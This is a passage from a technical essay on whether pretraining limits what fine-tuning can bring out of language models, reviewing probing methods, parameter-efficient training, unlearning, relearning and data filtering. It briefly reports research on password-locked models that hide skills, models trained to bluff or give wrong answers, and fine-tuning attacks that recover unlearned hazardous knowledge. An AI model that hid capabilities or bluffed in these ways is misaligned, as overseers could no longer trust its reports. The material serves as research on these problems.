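Knowledge is perfect when K is 1. The scores can come from the model's token probabilities, which measure *external* knowledge, or from a probe, which measures *internal* knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked.

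One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", was paired with each of four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when the score was Gemma-2-9B's probability of writing the answer, in five when the model was asked to judge the answers, and in all eight when the probe scored them.

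The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. The three models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, had been through post-training. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model, included its most likely answer, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each. This was meant to stop the probe from just detecting which questions were easy for the model.

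The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, which was better at judging answers when asked.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one on about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions. When Gekhman and colleagues also required the model's probability of writing the reference answer to be below 1%, the 9% fell to 7.2%.

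### Where probes and pass@k disagree

On that 9% of questions, the model lacks the fact if the test is success within 1,000 attempts but has it if the test is the probe's ranking. The tests also disagree in the other direction, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other. The samples included a correct answer on 44.3% of questions, but the probe chose a correct one on only 23.7%. So on about a fifth of the questions, the model wrote a correct answer at least once but the probe ranked a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were guesses.

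The 9% figure depends on the sampling budget, and more sampling would probably turn up some of the missing answers.

The probe may also have learned partly to prefer the dataset's style. Every correct answer in its training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. The added reference answers share the dataset's style, so this preference would favor those answers too. A classifier given only the text of the answers would show how much this matters.

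### A strong enough probe can read anything

Decodability can't show that a model has a skill if the probe can be any size. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that when activations preserve all the information in the prompt, "a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task". A large probe trained to read the solutions of equations from a model's activations could learn to recover each equation and solve it itself. It could do the same with an untrained model, as long as different prompts produced different activations. A test that allows probes of any size would therefore credit an untrained model with every skill, as would a test that requires only a non-zero probability of success.

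One remedy is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights and count only the difference, but this doesn't always work if the measure is accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, note that probe accuracy is often not substantially higher for pretrained networks than for random ones. Earlier researchers had to shrink the probe or its training set to see a clear difference.

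Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label words with parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They also created a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real labels.

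Control tasks only measure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb in a control task, so the best solution is a lookup table. A probe could be bad at memorising such a table and still learn a real rule without the model's help.

### Counting the probe's effort

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label that the probe predicts with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions are cheap. The receiver also needs the probe, and there are two ways to charge for it. The *variational code* charges for it directly:

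L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[log₂ p(labels | activations)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. A probe that needs precise, unusual weights costs more. The *online code* sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each one:

L = t₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations)

The first block has t₁ labels with C possible values each, and pᵢ is the probe trained on everything sent so far. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with this code, using a probe with two hidden layers.

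| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but it needed far more bits to encode the random labels. Code length distinguishes structure in the activations from the probe's own fitting of the labels, and it changed little when the probe's size did.

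Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit on the probe into the definition of information. Let V be the set of permitted probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given activations X, is the lowest average cost that any permitted probe f can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | X)]

*V-information* is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing the activations:

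I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For a yes-or-no label with even odds, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best permitted probe always assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label, about 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the V-information is about 0.85 bits.

Ordinary mutual information, which puts no limit on the reader's computing power, can't increase when a network processes its input. By that measure, a maths problem already contains at least as much information about its answer as any activation computed from it. V-information can increase because it depends on what the reader is able to compute. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is almost useless to a reader with limited computing power until someone decrypts it. Pretraining can likewise enable a model to turn an answer that the prompt only implies into a form such a reader can use.

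The result still depends on V, the set of probes allowed. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is "yes" when they match. A linear probe extracts 0 bits, while a probe with a small hidden layer extracts the full 1 bit. A finding that a model lacks some information therefore shows only that the probes in V can't extract it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, subtract what a baseline B already provides. They train one probe on the baseline together with the activations h and another on the baseline alone, padded with zeros:

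Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

If performance is measured in bits, this estimates the V-information that h adds to B. In ELMo, layer 1 seemed clearly better than layer 2 for parts of speech, scoring 0.20 bits above a baseline of plain word embeddings, compared with 0.16 for layer 2. The conditional measure gave 0.22 for layer 1 and 0.20 for layer 2, so most of what layer 2 had dropped was already in the baseline. For a pretraining ceiling, B could be the activations of a random network, so that the score would count only what pretraining had made readable.

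### Hidden knowledge or a badly placed threshold?

Some knowledge that seems to need a probe is already visible in the model's output probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half did. A linear probe distinguished the conclusions that followed from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.964 on unfamiliar logical structures.

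They then looked at the margin, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin alone ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, but it was positive on every trial, so the model always answered YES. Moving the cutoff from zero to a single value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level, mostly by shifting the margins in the same way.

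| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as model size increased. These models were post-trained, but the 0.6B base model showed the same bias towards YES, so post-training didn't create it.

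A bad threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how answers rank, which a cutoff doesn't change. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's own verdict on each answer among their external scores. For rare facts, a real gap between internal and external scores seems to remain in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Checking a short deduction is also plausibly easier to express than recalling a record label.

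Villuri and colleagues also found that a probe can succeed without tracking the reasoning. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt, because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the score fell to 0.592 without the premises but stayed at 0.915 with them. In a separate test in which models wrote their own conclusions, ten surface features such as length and format predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

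### Recognising an answer and producing one

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates stored facts from recalled ones without using probes. It tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model *encodes* a fact if it can usually supply it when given the article text that precedes it. It *knows* the fact if it can usually answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction, such as where a band first played and which band first played there.

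GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Most models did worse on reversed questions, but not when the correct answer appeared in a list of options. Models can therefore recall some facts that look hidden if they get a better prompt or write more before answering. The encoding test is generous, though, because it includes about a hundred words of the original article, which may help a model guess.

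When a question has few possible answers, being able to recognise the right one is enough to produce it. If a probe reliably recognises the right record label, a program can score all 10,000 labels on a list and return the best one. Scoring every candidate is impossible for a proof, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵³ possible 500-token texts. Even a probe that perfectly recognised finished proofs would be no help until the model happened to write one. A probe that could tell which next token leads to a proof would be far more useful, because a program could build the proof by scoring at most 16 million candidate tokens. The relevant test for a procedure, such as writing a proof, is therefore whether a probe can read the next step from the activations.

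Most probing studies of maths and code test something weaker. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports that probes detected security flaws in Python code with 72–77% accuracy, while the same models' prompted answers were right 49–52% of the time. The test code came from the same source as the probes' training data, and detecting a flaw doesn't show that a model can write the secure version. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) finds that probes can read from the activations, along separate directions, whether a maths problem is solvable and whether the model will call it solvable. Neither result shows that the model can solve the problem.

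*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to a procedure. It trained a small transformer on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without goal labels. A linear probe identified the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy from activations halfway through the network, up from 30% in earlier layers. This is some evidence that pretraining can build a plan-like representation, but the model must still turn a subgoal into actions.

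### Is the decoded information used?

A probe can read information that the rest of the network ignores. An early method made this problem worse by doing without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave a model each statement in two versions, one marked true and one marked false. They searched for a probe whose outputs for the pair, p⁺ and p⁻, made this quantity small:

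(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair, such as what a character in a story believes. With 100 pairs, 2¹⁰⁰ labellings satisfy both conditions perfectly, and only one of them matches the truth. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites later work in which supervised linear probes recovered the correct answers from "quirky" models, which researchers had deliberately trained to give some wrong answers.

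Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations and observing the output. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) corrupted hidden states at each layer while models answered factual questions. The components that mattered for correct answers also mattered for false ones based on strong associations. The paper concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A probe for "truth" may therefore be detecting recall, and if so, it would fail on a well-remembered falsehood.

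Interventions can also reveal an ability that prompts don't. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on synthetic shapes. At some points in training, directly changing the model's internal representation produced an image with the right combination of properties when an ordinary prompt still didn't. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the network itself produced the image.

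*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. It copies a hidden state from a run in which the model reasons in writing into a run in which it must answer immediately. The copied state led to the right answer 17% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of the time in Qwen 2.5 7B. The later layers can evidently use some of these states. But the written reasoning helped produce them, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have reached the same state without that reasoning.

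### Can a probe predict what fine-tuning will achieve?

A ceiling claim needs a test that can be run before fine-tuning, such as a probe. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would extend what it learned in fine-tuning. They took a relation that models had already learned, such as the continent of each place, and replaced each possible answer with a random animal, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some places, for example that Paris goes with crab, without explaining the rule. Then they asked it about places they had left out, such as Munich.

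They repeated this for 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, some of them base models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from each model's activations. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. After they controlled for that ability, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text, the probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

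The probe also predicted some of the fine-tuned models' mistakes. The probe's three highest-ranked answers for a place included the model's wrong answer in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors at random.

This is the best evidence that decodability measures something relevant to fine-tuning. It doesn't establish a ceiling, because a correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained and doesn't identify a level below which fine-tuning must fail. The task also only requires the model to attach new labels to categories it already has, and learning a new method of proof may not depend on decodability.

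Training can also leave readable information unused. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies RLVR runs that teach a model to bluff on problems whose answers can't be derived. A probe fitted to the starting checkpoint and then frozen still separated derivable from underivable problems with an AUC of 0.895 to 0.953 after the harder runs had collapsed. Being able to decode a skill before training therefore doesn't guarantee that training will bring it out.

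### What a decodability ceiling would forbid

With the slots filled in, the claim could read:

> Suppose a linear probe, trained on a stated number of labelled examples, predicts the right answer no more accurately from the starting checkpoint's activations than from a random network's. Then no fine-tuning method in a stated class makes that checkpoint succeed at the task.

One fine-tuned model that succeeded where the earlier probe had found nothing would refute a ceiling based on activations. Anyone claiming such a ceiling has to specify when the probe reads the activations, because a model can compute far more by writing out its steps than it can before its first token. Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves. The probe's AUC was 0.70 for paths of two or three moves and only 0.58 for four to six. Fine-tuning could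 probably teach the model to solve the longer paths by writing down the position after each move, which would refute a ceiling based on activations before the first token.

A defender could let the probe read the activations after the written steps. But steps supplied by a person or a stronger model would contain most of the solution, like the dictionary in an unreasonable translation prompt. So the starting checkpoint would have to write the steps itself, within a fixed number of tokens.

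Training with partial credit worked on one family of Sun and colleagues' robot-sorting puzzles but not on a harder one, although the model began with no successful programs in either. The puzzles would therefore make a good test. Before training, a researcher could use programs from another source to fit a probe that tells working programs from broken ones in each family. If the probe worked only on the family that the model later learned, decodability would have predicted a difference that pass@k could not. If the probe failed on both families, the model's later success on one would count against the ceiling.

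## How much training separates surfacing a skill from teaching it?

Unlike sampling, prompting and probing, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and it can bring out skills the other methods miss. In *The Elicitation Game*, for example, only fine-tuning brought out a password-locked coding skill. But fine-tuning can also teach new skills, and a model that does well on a subject only after training on a billion tokens about it has probably learned the subject from those tokens.

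### Claims without a training budget

People often make the ceiling claim without saying how much training they have in mind. Rathi and Radford (2026), for example, write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that "posttraining simply elicits these capabilities into a human-usable form". If a defender of the claim counts every skill that appears after fine-tuning as latent, the claim is circular, and no result could count against the ceiling.

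This version of the claim means little, because fine-tuning can teach a model invented facts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) paired random names with random birth years and fine-tuned a model until it got 98% of them right. The pretraining data can't have contained these pairs. Defending the claim by saying that the ability to memorise birth years was latent would change it from a claim about what the model knows to one about what it can learn.

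If training after pretraining is unlimited, the claim that pretraining sets a ceiling on capability is trivially false. A developer could fine-tune on trillions of tokens, which would amount to a second pretraining. That much training turns even a network with random weights into a capable base model, so it could teach almost any skill that a network of that size can represent, whatever the starting checkpoint knew.

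A stated budget avoids both problems, but the claim needs two budgets, one for testing whether a skill is already in the model and a larger one for trying to teach it. If both are 100 examples, the claim that training can't produce a skill that fails the test is true by definition. A claim that could be false is that a skill that doesn't appear after 100 examples won't appear after a million either. One skill that appeared after 50,000 examples would refute it.

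### Examples and gradient steps

Examples are the easiest unit to count, but they vary in how much information they contain. One may be a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question and another a 4,000-token proof. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models needed one demonstration on some tasks and a few hundred on MMLU, although the skill was equally present in both cases. *Bits That Count* tries to correct for this variation by measuring excess description length, an estimate in bits of the generalisable information a model learns from its examples.

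A gradient step is one update to the weights, and its effect depends on the learning rate and the number of examples it averages over. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model to suppress a memorised secret and then trained it on the secret. The secret returned after one to three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited, while the unedited model took two. The paper concludes that the edits hadn't removed the secret, and a probe could still read it. The step count alone is weaker evidence, because a model that had never seen the secret might also learn it in a few steps. Deeb and Roger object to relearning times in general for the same reason, saying that they lack a reliable baseline.

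Unequal step counts can also distort comparisons between datasets. Results on an earlier benchmark suggested that text on the same topic as the forgotten material was best for restoring it. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the benchmark used a fixed number of passes through each dataset, so larger datasets got more updates. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared.

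A model may also relearn slowly because it is damaged and learns everything slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) controls for this by comparing models that start with the same general ability.

### The cost of a first success

Total compute is a better unit for reinforcement learning because it includes the answers that teach the model nothing. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the basic update for one problem x as

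∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing answer y and R(y) is the reward. If every sampled answer is wrong, every R is zero and so is the update.

Suppose the model samples 16 answers per group and p is 0.001. The chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6%

Only one group in 63 contains an answer to reward. A run that spent 1,000 steps on this problem, with one group per step, would generate 16,000 answers but get a training signal from about 16 groups.

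| p | Groups of 16 with a success | Average answers to first success | Tokens, at 4,000 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 20 | 80,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,000 | 4 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 62,500 | 1 million | 4 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 62.5 million | 1 billion | 4 trillion |

Most of the computation is spent at the start, because successes become common once training has raised p to a few percent. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one. A single success in the last row therefore takes about as much computation as training on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is on the scale of pretraining.

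Distillation avoids this search by supplying the solution. A 4,000-token solution from a teacher model counts as one example, as does a solution the student found after a thousand attempts. If the teacher had to search for its solution, that search isn't counted in the student's training budget. Researchers should therefore count all the sampling when they make claims about what a model can learn by itself. When they make claims about post-training in general, they should state whether they include the work of producing the demonstrations.

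### A handful of trained parameters

Researchers can also limit how many parameters training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained only a randomly chosen subset of parameters. They measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this training closed. For example, if the pretrained model scores 40% and the fully fine-tuned model 80%, a score of 60% closes half the gap.

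Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. These figures are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same with fewer. The pattern held across several task types, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models.

So few parameters can't store much, which means most of the capability must already be in the pretrained network. But the remaining 5% of the gap matters for the ceiling claim. In the example, closing 95% of the gap gives a score of 78%, and the last two points could include the only problems that required a new skill. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed could help distinguish elicitation from teaching. However, the logistic curve they fit to the relationship between parameters trained and gap closed rises smoothly, so it doesn't mark a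 point where elicitation ends and teaching begins.

Morris and colleagues went further with TinyLoRA, a method that trains numbers separate from the model's weights. It combines the dominant directions of each weight matrix in fixed random ways, and the trained numbers determine how much of each combination to add. Many layers can share these numbers, so training just thirteen of them can change weights throughout the network.

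They applied this to the already post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store the benchmark's answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Part of the gain may also come from matching the expected answer format, because another of their tables, with baselines from a different study, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K.

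The difference between the columns is evidence against treating the number of parameters as a property of the skill. Both runs began from the same checkpoint, so they had the same knowledge available. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. They suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning has to absorb the irrelevant details of each example answer, whereas a reward depends only on what matters.

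The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to perform equally well, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. Across six maths benchmarks, training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gain from full training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 29% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under a fixed limit of 196 parameters, most of the gain would therefore count as surfacing in the first model and as teaching in the second.

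### The same budget with random weights

A low parameter count is evidence about pretraining only if training the same number of parameters fails on an untrained network. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested transformers whose middle layers kept their random initial weights. They trained only the embeddings, which turn input tokens into lists of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final activations into token scores.

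With 1,024 numbers per token, these networks scored 100% on four tasks: adding ten-digit numbers, adding within a fixed modulus, finding a value in a long sequence, and checking whether parentheses balance. The parentheses task has a vocabulary of only four tokens. Training their input embeddings and the unembedding was enough, which comes to

2 × 4 × 1,024 = 8,192 parameters

That is within the range that closed 95% of the gap in Donoway and colleagues' experiments, but this network had no pretraining. If training 8,192 parameters proved that a skill was latent, then balancing parentheses would be a latent skill of random weights. Zhong and Andreas come close to this view when they conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before training.

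The random networks were much worse at memorising. When trained on arbitrary pairs of inputs and outputs, a narrower random network got 4.5% right, while a fully trained one of the same size got 80.5%. The random network also stored only about a seventh as much per trained parameter. Success after training only a small part of a network is therefore more convincing evidence that the network already stored facts than that it already had a simple algorithm.

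Training can even produce useful behaviour without changing any weight. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, obtained a working translation system by searching for connections to switch off in a random network. A training budget measured in changed weights would be zero here, although the search made a separate yes-or-no choice for every weight.

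The control supports the surfacing explanation for GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' randomly initialised model never got past 1.1%, so small updates that raise accuracy to 91% must depend on earlier training. *Neural Thickets* also finds that pretraining matters. Its method changes a model's weights at random, keeps the versions that do best on a task and combines them. Good versions are common near the weights of large, well-pretrained models but very rare near those of small or insufficiently trained ones.

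### Facts that the training could not have taught

Deeb and Roger designed a test that depends less on the size of the budget. They studied *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. If an unlearned model answers correctly after more fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have revealed the old knowledge or taught it again. They separated these possibilities by testing the model on facts that it hadn't seen during the fine-tuning:

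1. Choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts, or 628 questions.
4. Test it on the other 157.

Learning when one organisation was founded doesn't reveal when an unrelated war ended. If the held-out answers return, the model must still have had them. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a *recovery rate*:

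recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts / accuracy of the original model on the same facts

Both models go through the fine-tuning in step 3 before the test.

They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trains in reverse on the unwanted facts while preserving other abilities, another disrupts the activations those facts produce, and the third trains on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The methods had only hidden most of the knowledge, and fine-tuning on other facts brought it back.

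For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high with the method that disrupts activations, but it was below 35% with the other two. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a recovery rate this low may mean that almost nothing returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove.

The test may also have missed birthdays that were still in the model. To check whether it could find facts known to be present, the researchers taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then hid them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test can therefore recover fine-tuned facts in at least one case, which makes it more plausible that the low rates reflect removal. It could still miss facts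 hidden separately in different places.

As another control, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had never learned the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so the fine-tuning itself taught very little about them.

The test doesn't work for most skills. Practice on one set of coding problems can teach a model to solve others, so improvement on held-out problems could come from either surfacing or teaching. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method can't evaluate the unlearning of a skill such as coding. The test shows that fine-tuning can surface hidden facts, but it can't settle the dispute about reasoning.

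### Reviving knowledge with unrelated data

Later experiments examined which data restores unlearned knowledge. Yoon and colleagues used a model that had learned invented biographies of 200 authors through fine-tuning, and made it unlearn ten of the biographies. They then tested whether it could give those ten authors' full names after further fine-tuning, either on other questions about the same authors or on requests for the full names of different authors.

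Requests about different authors restored the names much more effectively. In one setting they took only a few updates, while questions about the right authors restored nothing even after many steps, even though those questions often contained the missing names. The match in form between the training and test questions mattered more. The biographies, like the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study, came from fine-tuning, so the low recovery rates for the birthdays don't hold for all fine-tuned facts.

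In another of their comparisons, filler text such as "Lorem ipsum" restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text on Harry Potter did, even though filler can't teach the plot of a novel. However, the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the improvement may have come from the model writing fluent sentences again.

Results on larger benchmarks differ on whether unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the unlearned biology knowledge by training on generic web text, in most cases within 100 steps. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that training on one unlearned subject, biology or cybersecurity, also revived the other, but training on unrelated examples revived neither.

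Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied networks small enough that their knowledge could be read directly from the weights. Each two-layer network learned several logical rules and then had one erased. Two of the three erasure methods edited the trained network, while the third, distillation, trained a new network without any examples of the unwanted rule. The table shows how many passes through the data, up to a limit of 60, it took to recover the rule.

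| Erasure method | Training on the erased rule | Training on other rules only | Runs that recovered from other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse | 7 | 37 | 46% |
| Subtracting the weight change that strengthens the rule | 10 | 14 | 83% |
| Distillation without the rule | 17 | Never | 0% |

The distilled network had never learned the rule, so its 17 passes are the training needed to teach the rule. Surfacing the rule after training in reverse took seven passes. This difference would be hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers had made each network. Training on the other rules separated the cases much better, because it revived the rule in many of the edited networks and in none of the distilled ones. These are toy networks, but a similar contrast appears in language models.

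### Models that never read the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested language models that lacked certain knowledge from the start. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents. They then tried to teach the missing material by fine-tuning for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

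The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted topic, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. As in the toy networks, unrelated training could revive hidden knowledge but couldn't supply knowledge the model had never learned.

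These results support the claim that the knowledge is absent relative to a given fine-tuning budget. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A stronger attack might succeed within the same budget. The 305 million tokens are also less than 0.1% of what the models saw in training, so the experiment can't show that the knowledge is beyond the reach of post-training in general.

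The filtered models lacked the facts, but they could still read about the subject and answer questions on it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore removed a capability only if the capability is measured with closed-book questions.

Other filtering experiments show how much the required score affects the result. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining token by token. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning is needed to close such a gap. They trained models with about a billion parameters and counted the tokens of medical research text each one needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting it.

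| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine throughout pretraining | 2.09 million |

The document-filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of training, about 1/3,000 of the amount that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and filters, and they also defined success differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions.

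The last row also shows why slow learning doesn't prove that a model knows less. The suppressed model had processed more medical text than the document-filtered one, because every 50 steps the researchers trained it in reverse on some of the removed documents. It still needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up. That training had made medicine harder to learn, so the number of tokens needed depended on this added difficulty as well as on what the model already knew.

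## Can the information that fine-tuning adds be counted in bits?

Training examples vary widely in how much information they contain, so two groups of researchers count bits instead of examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much of what a model learns from its training data carries over to new data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help. Both approaches make "already in the model" a matter of degree, because the fewer bits it takes to bring out a skill, the more of it the model already had.

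### Sending labels to someone with the same model

Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of questions with their correct answers, called labels, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of the starting checkpoint and have agreed on every detail of the training. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model as hers. Instead of sending billions of weights, she sends the labels, one at a time:

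1. Both run the current model on the next question.
2. Alice encodes the correct label using the model's probabilities. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
3. Bob decodes the label using the same probabilities.
4. Both train on the label, which keeps their models identical.

This is the online code that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that here the language model itself does the learning. Some of the bits Alice sends don't help the model with new questions. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new labels. The result is the *excess description length* (EDL):

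EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L_test

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss per label on unseen questions. Further passes through the data add nothing to the first term, because Bob already has the labels.

Suppose two checkpoints train on five four-option questions. Both start at the guessing rate and end up giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 on new questions. Encoding each label then takes 0.15 bits.

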